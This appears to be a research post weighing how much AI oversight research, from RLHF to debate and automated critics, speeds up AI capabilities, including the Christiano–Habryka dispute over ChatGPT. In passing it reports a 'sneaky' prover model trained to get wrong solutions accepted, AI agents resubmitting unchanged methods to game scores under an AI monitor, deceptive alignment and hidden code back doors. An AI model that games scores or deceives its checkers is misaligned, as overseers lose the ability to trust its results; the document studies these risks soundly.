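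The training also relied on an answer key, because it kept a critique only if the critique was relevant and the revised answer was correct. No such key exists for a research plan or a million-line program. Where one does exist, a lab could train on the answers directly. Jin and colleagues compare the trained model only with its own starting point, so the result does not show what the critiques added beyond training on the answers.

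Other experiments have the same limitation. Xie and colleagues' critic raised coding scores, and the Qwen Team's better checks improved benchmark results, but programs could test the answers in both cases. Elasky and colleagues showed that debate can produce more accurate labels, but not that training on those labels makes a model more capable. The direct evidence that oversight research speeds up capabilities is therefore strongest for tasks that programs can check, where a lab needs oversight least.

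Better oversight can also make a model somewhat less capable. In 2024 OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The prover alternated between a helpful role and a "sneaky" one, in which it tried to get wrong solutions accepted. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* describes the aim as text that people could follow and verify more easily, and the result as a balance between accuracy and clarity. A lab that cared only about benchmark scores would have trained for accuracy alone. In the formula, a method like this could have a negative spillover through training. Clearer answers may still attract customers in fields such as medicine, where people have to check them.

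### Sales and publication

Anthropic's constitutional AI is probably the clearest case of a related method reaching a lab's main products. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI judgements replace many of the human ones in training. Anthropic has said it trains its Claude models this way. *Reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight* describes the method as a step towards oversight by AI alone. But the method was originally meant to make models harmless, and learning to refuse a dangerous request does not make a model a better programmer. Public accounts do not separate the method's effect on ability from the effects of the rest of Claude's training.

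Its effect on sales could be larger, because companies advertise reliability. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it listed fewer hallucinations (confident false statements), better instruction following and less sycophancy alongside improvements in writing, coding and health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 as a tool for office work and claimed that its individual statements were 33% less likely to be wrong than GPT-5.2's. *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, by Brodsky, McConnon and Hong, quotes an IBM engineer who found GPT-5 "much more reliable" and cheap enough for heavy use by AI agents. IBM sells AI services, so it has an interest in such products doing well.

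These claims show that reliability attracts customers, but not that oversight research produced it, since more capable models make fewer mistakes anyway. Sycophancy is a partial exception. Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested, the more capable ones were more sycophantic, so greater capability alone would not have fixed the problem. A method that did fix it would look like pure safety progress on their test and could still bring in customers. A low correlation with capability therefore does not rule out a spillover through sales.

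Suppose a lab earns $50 billion a year, and better oversight raises that by 2%, or $1 billion. If the lab spends half of the extra money on research computing, its $20 billion computing budget grows by 2.5%. Christiano guessed that 10% more researchers would speed up progress by 3%. If the same ratio holds for computing power, the lab moves 0.75% faster and gains almost three days in a year. All these inputs are assumptions, so the estimate is rough. If the new customers came from a rival, the rival has $1 billion less to spend, and the world may not get the capability any sooner.

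The speedup from publishing oversight research is harder to express in days. Jin and colleagues, who work at a university, built on published research into weak-to-strong training, debate and critics, much of it from labs. They released their code, so any developer can now try to improve a model with it. GPQA also spread from oversight research into the tables that companies publish when they launch a model. A good benchmark helps engineers see which changes work, but they had many others, and nobody has estimated how much slower they would have been without GPQA.

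### Krueger and Christiano on the AI chief executive

Even if researchers could measure all three routes, they might disagree about how much of the speed-up to count as harm. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling, raised the question in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. A common example in the field is an AI chief executive, whose decisions people could not judge unaided. Krueger thinks nobody should build one, since he wants AI kept to work that people can judge themselves. For anyone who shares that goal, a method for supervising an AI chief executive mainly helps people build one, so scalable oversight "does in fact look mostly like capabilities research".

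Christiano replied that the danger lies in a model's capability, whatever its job. He thinks speeding up the scaling of language models is probably harmful on balance, and he wants norms against creating models that could take over the world. But if labs build such models anyway and refuse to supervise complex work, they can train them only on signals from the outside world, such as a company's reported profits. The models would then learn to predict and manipulate those signals. Not training the models to act would also be unsafe, because a single developer could cause a catastrophe by fine-tuning one.

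He also thinks that making a model of a given size more useful could plausibly reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. A developer could then get the same work from a smaller model, and he thinks training bigger models is by far the largest source of that risk.

Krueger replied that the two norms need not compete, because people worried and coordinated enough to stop building bigger models would probably also agree not to train them for complicated tasks. He added that without reinforcement learning and similar techniques, developers might not get agents for a long time. Another participant objected that a model that only answers questions becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer. Krueger counted that as deliberately building an agent, but conceded that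 somebody else might do it.

Developers have since had AI attempt complicated tasks. GPT-5.4 can operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI sells it for professional work. Christiano's case for supervising such tasks is now stronger, because a lab's oversight team no longer decides whether AI attempts them. However, his distinction between directing a model and making it smarter has become harder to maintain. Reinforcement learning now adds a good deal of ability after a model's initial training, so a better judge can make a model more useful and more dangerous without increasing its size.

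Krueger's alternative would have spillovers too. He wanted models to learn simple behaviour robustly from limited human feedback, and said this would probably require improving sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example. One commenter pointed out that this is itself a capability advance, and that safety research with no such effects is possible but has to stay far from machine learning. Krueger largely agreed, but still preferred a norm of doing less ambitious things properly.

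Hendrycks agreed with Krueger's suspicion for a different reason. He expected capabilities researchers to make superhuman training signals a top priority once these became feasible, so he thought safety researchers could work on something with fewer side effects. He made an exception for oversight of specific human values, such as superhuman judgement about wellbeing.

Krueger and Christiano disagree about which date the *a* in the formula should refer to. Suppose an oversight method lets companies use AI for uncheckable work five days sooner, and brings forward models capable of causing a catastrophe by one day. Christiano would attribute most of the harm to the one day and could regard the five as a benefit. Krueger would count the five days as harm too, because he wants to prevent such uses. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the spillover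 is a net harm or a net benefit.

### Days gained through training

None of the experiments reports its result in days, but the training route allows a rough estimate. Suppose that reinforcement learning and other later training supply half of a year's progress, that a third of this progress is on tasks without an answer key, and that a new oversight method makes training on those tasks 10% more productive. In its first year of use, the method brings capabilities forward by

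a = 365 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/10 ≈ 6 days

If the 1,000 researchers contribute a tenth of the method, their share is about 0.6 days. If the method makes the training 50% more productive, their share is about 3 days, close to the worked example's limit of 3.7. Sales and publication would add to both figures.

This range matters more, proportionally, when oversight work is compared with no work than when it is compared with capabilities work. If an earlier day is worth $27 billion, the oversight team has to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.0085 percentage points to match capabilities work if the oversight work has a spillover of 0.6 days, and by 0.0065 points, about a quarter less, if the spillover is 3 days. If an earlier day instead costs $27 billion, the team has to cut the risk by more than 0.0005 points to do better than no work with the smaller spillover, and by more than 0.0025 points, five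 times as much, with the larger one.

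## What does the history of training on human feedback show?

RLHF is the clearest real example of a capability spillover, because safety researchers developed it and it then became part of a hugely successful product. Estimates of the spillover's size differ widely. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, guesses that his work there brought powerful AI a few days closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guesses that ChatGPT brought it two to four months closer, and he gives RLHF at least half the credit.

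### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human feedback in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgement was too expensive to be a practical way to train AI, so they took little interest in what would happen once people could no longer judge the AI's work. He worked on RLHF to overcome the objection about expense and move on to that harder problem.

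At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered using feedback generated by an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. They worked with researchers at DeepMind to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using people's judgements. Christiano hoped to apply the method to language models by mid-2018 and to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

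Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, also planned to start with RLHF and go beyond it through debate. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, after building a lot of software for training them at scale. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and brought the method close to production quality. Some of the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, then applied it to OpenAI's products, while others studied tasks that people need AI help with.

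The product work led to InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3. That model had learned to predict text from the internet and often continued a request instead of carrying it out. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' outputs. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

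The gap was larger when the models were the same size. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of good answers. They also preferred it in 73% of comparisons with a GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' example answers.

The last figure matters for the later dispute because imitation was the obvious alternative to RLHF. If the odds in such comparisons multiply, the imitation model would have beaten plain GPT-3 about 67% of the time, compared with 85% for InstructGPT. This estimate is rough, because the same method predicts that InstructGPT would beat a model trained on a public collection of language tasks 87% of the time, but Ouyang and colleagues measured 78%.

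RLHF also took little computing. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. The imitation model took another 4.9 and InstructGPT another 60, together less than 2% of the amount used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models, a conclusion that a lab interested only in sales could also have reached.

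RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores below GPT-3's on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training text back in. RLHF seems mainly to have made abilities the model already had easier to use.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these before reinforcement learning began. ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Anyone could use it for free, and MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million users by January. It also reports a $10 billion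 deal with Microsoft, which was building the technology into Office and its Bing search engine.

### What Christiano and Habryka claim

Christiano defends RLHF research by arguing that harder oversight methods needed it first. Debate and recursive reward modelling both train a model on the verdicts of an expensive judge, so researchers could not build them before showing that such training works. He also thinks it is hard to interest anyone in how RLHF might eventually fail if nobody has implemented it. Finally, he argues that if safety researchers avoided every problem whose solution makes AI more useful, they would lack engineering experience when they needed it.

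He estimates that his work on RLHF sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Three tenths of a percent of four years is 4.4 days, which fits his guess of a few days. He "wildly" guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in that period, but not among the top 10. He argues that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF and that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thinks losing a week in 2018 mattered little, because so few people were then working to reduce the risks of AI.

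Habryka, the commenter who compared ChatGPT to another $10 billion of investment in capabilities, credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he called roughly the only difference between it and GPT-3. He also complained that defenders of RLHF had earlier told him that a lack of it could not be holding back sales of AI, because capabilities researchers would then already have been working on it. Yet they also said their work might not happen without them. It is hard to make both claims and also dismiss the downsides. A researcher who takes credit for making later oversight work possible sooner should also count the earlier arrival of products as a downside.

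Christiano accepts that timing matters to both the benefits and the harms of the early work on RLHF. He expected RLHF to be developed eventually, but thought it was valuable to have it early and start on the next problem. He concedes that the benefit was smaller than he expected. He had thought that debate and similar methods would start to work on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have waited for larger models and meanwhile worked on approaches suited to small ones. This counts against the early work even if it did little harm.

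He also thinks his critics focus on the wrong work, and that a better argument that safety researchers did harm would be that they helped train language models at all. Irving's team may be an example, because software for training models at scale is useful to a lab whatever it trains them to do.

### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Investment also depended on the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), decisions at Google, GPT-3 and many other things. He argued that if each had an effect as large as the one Habryka claimed, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain.

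He later corrected part of this argument. Independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than their sizes, so if AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred such causes could each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²). Another commenter pointed out that two founders who could not have built a company without each other can each claim credit for all of it.

Habryka based his $10 billion figure on a guess that total AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and he attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to how well products did. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that amount to be worth $10 billion, which he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

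Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. On Habryka's definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. A third participant thought the totals were inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger share, but Habryka had justified the $10 billion as a share of the variation in the total, so that figure would presumably shrink too.

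Both then translated the money into time.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5 percent more investment in a single year | Less than a week |
| Christiano | 2–5 percent more investment, if it lasts | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
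| Habryka | ChatGPT, including its effect on competition | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thinks the additional money sped up advanced AI three to five times as much per dollar as the average AI investment. He argued that much of it went to companies trying to build general AI rather than to applications. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks gives 3 to 20 weeks, which contains Habryka's range of 8 to 16. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT made a very large difference to the race between companies.

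Habryka and Christiano disagree just as much about RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect. If RLHF gets half the credit, Habryka's estimate implies a speed-up of 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thinks that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. If that leaves RLHF with a tenth of the credit, his estimate of 1 to 4 weeks falls to 0.7 to 2.8 days. In the worked example's pessimistic case, a speed-up of 4 to 8 weeks is worth accepting only if the research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.023 to 0.046 percentage points. For a speed-up of three days, the required cut is 0.0025 percentage points.

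Habryka's main worry is that ChatGPT drew more companies into the race, and that Google and Microsoft are less careful than the labs that led it before. He thinks this would also make regulation harder. Another participant replied that large companies sometimes favour rules that burden smaller competitors, and that sudden, disruptive products can make the public more willing to regulate.

### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

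Two OpenAI models from 2022 come close to a direct test of RLHF against imitation. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and model outputs that raters had given top marks. It trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares the two. Scale AI had an interest in the result because it supplied OpenAI with the human feedback.

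When the prompt contained four examples, the imitation model correctly classified 91.6% of 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and the RLHF model 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the imitation model's, and about the same as the imitation model's with examples. The RLHF model was also much better at writing rhyming verse, but its answers were about 65% longer, even when the task was to summarise.

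These results help explain why users of the models disagreed so much. A developer who knows how to write a prompt with examples would have noticed little improvement. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who used the models most days, found the step from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 larger than the next one, to text-davinci-003. But the members of the public who made ChatGPT a success do not usually put worked examples in their questions.

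The test is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Text-davinci-002 was also trained on outputs that people rated highly, which some researchers count as a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its good performance therefore shows that a lab could do without one training algorithm, but not that it could do without human ratings.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, provided messier evidence in February 2023, when it became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result commercially unviable. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. He noted that Sydney often repeated itself, whereas text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which both lacked RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users more ways to provoke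 it. Another participant suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

People also dispute whether rivals would soon have done the same. Habryka knew of no other capabilities lab with an RLHF system except Anthropic, which he set aside because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences, in September 2022, but Irving was one of its authors, so it hardly counts as independent either. Google's earlier chatbots were made more for fun than for practical work such as rewriting code, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an automated summary of an interview with John Schulman.

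Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT, as Dwarkesh Patel says when introducing that interview. Christiano argues that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, turned to language models because of GPT-3 and would have built something equally good without the safety team's work. Habryka thinks Schulman cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI, though neither his claim nor Christiano's can now be tested.

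The remaining explanation is the free chat window. Jan Leike, whose alignment team had worked on InstructGPT, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT. Their modest reception suggests that the interface and the price mattered a great deal. But text-davinci-003 came out only two days before ChatGPT, so the public had little time to respond to an RLHF version of GPT-3.5 without a chat window.

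The interface and the training probably depended on each other. The chat window brought in people who would not write elaborate prompts, and RLHF made the model work for them, so a tenth of the credit seems too little for RLHF. Christiano's argument about timing is stronger. He expected the public to discover what language models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought the additional investment forward by only four months, the effect is roughly two days, about a third of his estimate for a full year. However, GPT-4 used RLHF too, so its release date does not show how long the discovery would have taken without the method.

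### How far the case carries over to 2026

RLHF had such a large effect partly because few people in the industry were looking for it. It took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and made the model far more useful to customers, yet a small group of safety researchers did much of the early work. Labs now invest heavily in training signals, and capabilities researchers look for better ones themselves, as the Qwen Team did with its checks for code. Another oversight researcher is now less likely to find such a valuable, low-compute method that everyone else has missed.

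A similar gap may still exist on tasks that people cannot check. If current models can already plan research or run long projects better than their training leads them to, an oversight method that brought out this ability could be as large a step as InstructGPT. The consequences might be worse, because a better judge of model outputs could now make a model more capable as well as more pleasant to use. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* credits RLHF at the time of ChatGPT with improving format, style and the product, but reinforcement learning now adds ability too.

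RLHF is also an unrepresentative example, discussed because it turned out to matter so much. Members of the same small group were working on debate and amplification in those years, and neither led to anything like ChatGPT. Treating RLHF as typical would exaggerate the spillover from most oversight projects, but leaving it out would miss the rare project that accounts for much of the total. If the 1,000 researchers in the worked example have a 5% chance of producing a method that brings powerful AI four weeks closer, that adds 1.4 days to their expected spillover, more than twice the lower estimate of 0.6 days from better training alone.

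The benefits should also come sooner than they did for the first RLHF researchers, who waited years for models large enough to make debate worth testing. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues show that today's models are large enough, so an oversight researcher can at least test now whether a method works on the models a lab is selling.

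## How much would happen without the extra researcher?

Today's models are capable enough for an oversight researcher to test her methods on them, but whoever would have had her job instead could have done the same. The counterfactual share of her work excludes whatever that person, or another lab, would have achieved without her.

### Who would have had the job?

Suppose Ana takes an oversight post at a lab, where she does 100 units of useful work a year. If she had declined, the lab would have hired Ben, who would have done 80. Because Ana accepts, Ben goes to a non-profit, where he does 70 units of oversight work. The non-profit would otherwise have hired Carla, who would have done 50 and who now leaves the field. Ana's decision therefore adds 40 units a year, 20 at the lab and 20 at the non-profit.

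| | Lab post | Non-profit post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | Ana, 100 | Ben, 70 | 170 |
| Ana declines | Ben, 80 | Carla, 50 | 130 |

Ana adds 40 units, so her share is 0.4. If Carla had not been available, the non-profit's post would have stayed empty without Ana, and Ana would have added 90 units. Her share is high where good candidates are scarce and low where funded posts are scarce.

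Ana's results could also persuade the lab to fund a second post, in which case she deserves credit for part of what its holder achieves. If the lab gives her team a fixed amount of computing power, her experiments delay her colleagues'. And if Carla then takes a capabilities job, Ana's decision to work on oversight has added somebody to capabilities research.

The same adjustment applies to the job Ana turned down. If it was on a capabilities team, that team hires someone else, and capabilities research loses only the difference between Ana's contribution and that person's. A researcher with two offers should therefore subtract the likely replacement's contribution from their own in each job. When a manager creates a new oversight post, nobody like Ben would otherwise have filled it, but hiring from another lab's oversight team may only move the work between labs.

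### Sooner rather than never

Work that somebody else would eventually have done still makes a difference until they would have done it. Suppose that in January a team finds a way to catch sabotaged code, and that another lab would have found the same method in July. If the method's benefit is spread evenly over five years, the six months account for a tenth of it, so *k* is 0.1.

The benefit is unlikely to be so even. If the first models able to hide serious sabotage appear in March, those six months could include the disaster that the method would prevent, and *k* could be close to 1. If such models are three years away, the lab would have the method in time anyway. An early result is then useful mainly because researchers can build on it, which was Christiano's reason for working on RLHF early.

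Nearly every capabilities advance would happen eventually without the extra researcher, so the formula measures how many days sooner it arrives. But a lead gained now may not last. Suppose a training trick puts the leading lab two months ahead, and its rivals would find the same trick ten weeks later. After ten weeks, the direct advantage is gone. Much more powerful systems, still years away, will arrive sooner only if researchers use those ten weeks to get further than they otherwise would have.

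### More researchers, same chips

An additional capabilities researcher may also achieve little because her colleagues are already using the chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research on algorithms with an equation of this form:

speed of improvement = θ · Q^φ · F(compute, labour)^λ

Q is the quality of existing algorithms, and φ captures whether good algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for people getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling both staff and research compute speeds up improvement by only 41 percent.

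The function F describes how far labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute replace each other fairly easily, and when it is 0, more of one is no use without more of the other. If a careful researcher can learn from one small experiment what a careless one learns from ten large ones, more people help even without more chips. But if ideas need testing at nearly full scale, a new researcher mostly adds another idea that has to wait for compute.

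Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily labour and compute substitute for each other from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of computing, so they could check how strongly the labs shifted towards compute. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that the two are good substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the newest models, which become more expensive as models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

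Both estimates rest on 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. They both later co-wrote a paper that calls these findings inconclusive and cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, compared with the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

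The later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), offers a simpler approach. If a lab spends efficiently, its last dollar on researchers adds as much to research effort as its last dollar on chips. In that case, 1 percent more researchers raises research effort by 1 percent times researchers' share of research spending. One estimate the paper cites puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, 10 percent more researchers would add about 3 percent to research effort, which matches Christiano's guess. If the share has since fallen to a tenth, the same increase would add about 1 percent.

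The worked example already includes this crowding, because it assumes that 10 percent more people speed up progress by only 3 percent. Its counterfactual share for capabilities should therefore cover only replacement and rediscovery, or it would subtract crowding twice.

Chips probably limit oversight research less than they limit capabilities research. An experiment with human judges needs participants more than chips, and Anthropic says that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But training a model against a judge also needs chips, and it would test oversight more realistically than a fixed set of questions.

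### Which mistakes does a lab lose money on?

In the discussion of *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, Hendrycks argued that safety researchers can leave superhuman supervision to capabilities researchers, who will pursue it for profit once it is feasible. He also complained that the alignment teams with enough compute were already working mostly on this problem and neglecting research with fewer side effects. In the formula, he is claiming that *k* is small for the oversight work with the largest capability spillover.

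Much of what has happened since supports him. Capabilities teams now build critics and automatic checks of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude now produces so much code. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If Claude cuts the writing to 48 minutes, the total falls from ten hours to 2.8. Halving the review time would once have saved 10 percent of the total but now saves 36 percent, so a lab has reason to speed up review even without a safety team.

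A lab benefits from saving an hour of a reviewer's time whether the reviewer catches sabotage or only approves code faster. Its financial incentive to catch a mistake depends on who would notice it.

| Mistake | Who is likely to notice | Does the lab earn more by preventing it? |
|---|---|---|
| A program crashes | The customer, the same day | Yes |
| A report misstates what a source found | A careful customer, sometimes | To some extent |
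| Working code contains a hidden back door | Perhaps nobody until someone uses it | Little, unless customers pay for audits |
| Safety research wrongly clears the next model | Perhaps nobody before release | Usually not, since the lab can release sooner |

Bowkis and colleagues worry about the last row, where the automated research is convincing but wrong, so the lab believes it has succeeded and sees no need for a better judge. They distinguish this from an automated research programme that fails to find a way to align the next model. In that case the lab knows it has failed and has a reason to spend more.

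Hendrycks's argument is therefore strong for the first row and weak for the last. It also has a problem with timing, because companies that wait until superhuman supervision is feasible may start after they have models that need it. Safety researchers started working on RLHF while most others still thought it too expensive. But labs pay for some oversight that no customer sees, such as monitoring their own AI agents, so profit doesn't fully predict what they would do anyway.

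The same team can do work that would soon have been done without it and work that probably wouldn't. For example, a product team would soon have trained a code critic to find crashes, but it probably wouldn't have trained one to find back doors that pass every ordinary test.

The difference is large enough to change the comparison with capabilities research. This calculation uses the worked example's value of $27 billion for each day gained and the lower spillover estimate of 0.6 days. With a share of 0.1 for oversight and 0.5 for capabilities, the 1,000 oversight researchers have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.044 percentage points to do as much good as they would on capabilities. If the shares are swapped, 0.0013 points is enough. The first pair of shares seems reasonable for oversight that customers pay for. The second may suit oversight work on mistakes that nobody notices,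 compared with capabilities work that several labs are racing to finish.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Krueger, whose post Hendrycks was answering, accepts that this thought can justify oversight research but urges extreme caution with it. He says that at some point it suddenly stops being true, and one person's choice has a large effect on what others regard as acceptable. He adds that this tipping point differs for each kind of research.

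Suppose a lab needs ten people for a project to supervise an AI chief executive, which Krueger thinks nobody should build. One refusal stops the project if exactly ten people are willing to work on it, but changes nothing if 30 are. A researcher who doesn't know how many are willing might think every number from 1 to 50 equally likely. Her refusal would then almost always change nothing, but it has a 1 in 50 chance of preventing ten people's work, so on average it prevents a fifth of one person's work. The average is higher if her refusal also makes others less willing.

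The same arithmetic can favour joining a team. If a useful oversight project needs at least ten people and no company would fund it for profit, the tenth recruit makes the whole project possible.

One participant replied to Krueger that sometimes, if you don't do something, someone else really will, and thought that safety researchers should work with AI chief executives in mind. Krueger said he was ambivalent about such arguments. The participant now seems to be right about AI agents that do complicated work, since companies sell them and hardly anyone would notice one researcher's refusal. Researchers may still be able to influence a narrower norm, such as one against labs releasing a model on the strength of safety research that their staff cannot check.

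### When the other candidate is an AI system

Without the extra researcher, an AI agent may soon do the work instead. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how well agents can do one kind of safety research. It covered ten faults that public benchmarks already measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

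For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open-weight model. An agent read a survey of earlier work, wrote up a training method and submitted its code to an AI monitor. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement achieved:

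fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about.

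Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $130 in that time, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not see how their ideas performed and then revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the model on every benchmark while preserving its general abilities, so the agents had a low standard to beat. Researchers at frontier labs might also have done better than the people in the study.

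A second test gives more evidence about how much would happen without an extra researcher. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. When good benchmarks already measure a fault, a person who suggests fixes may therefore add very little to what agents would find in a day.

People still chose and validated the benchmarks, which mattered because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Chen and colleagues' study does not cover hard-to-supervise work, and they give scalable oversight as an example. Their monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, which is easy to catch when there is a score. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment research to speed up less than capabilities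 research, because the hardest faults may appear only in tasks that last for days.

It is difficult for outsiders to check how far AI has taken over research inside the labs. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By its own account, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work and does none of it without people. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and used AI to help produce the ratings. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that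 nearly all evidence on the subject comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since had unusually close access. In November AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain how to interpret it.

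### Does the extra researcher's lead last?

If better models speed up research, an advance made today helps produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would be enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Let *E* be the percentage by which the discovery of new algorithms speeds up when existing algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. *E* includes both the direct effect of earlier ideas and the help researchers get from better models. Progress accelerates by itself if *E* is above 1.

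Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this figure is very likely too high, because staff were reporting their own productivity. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

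Their equations also imply something about a single researcher. If her work puts algorithms slightly ahead of where they would have been, that lead shrinks each year at the rate

(1 − E) · g

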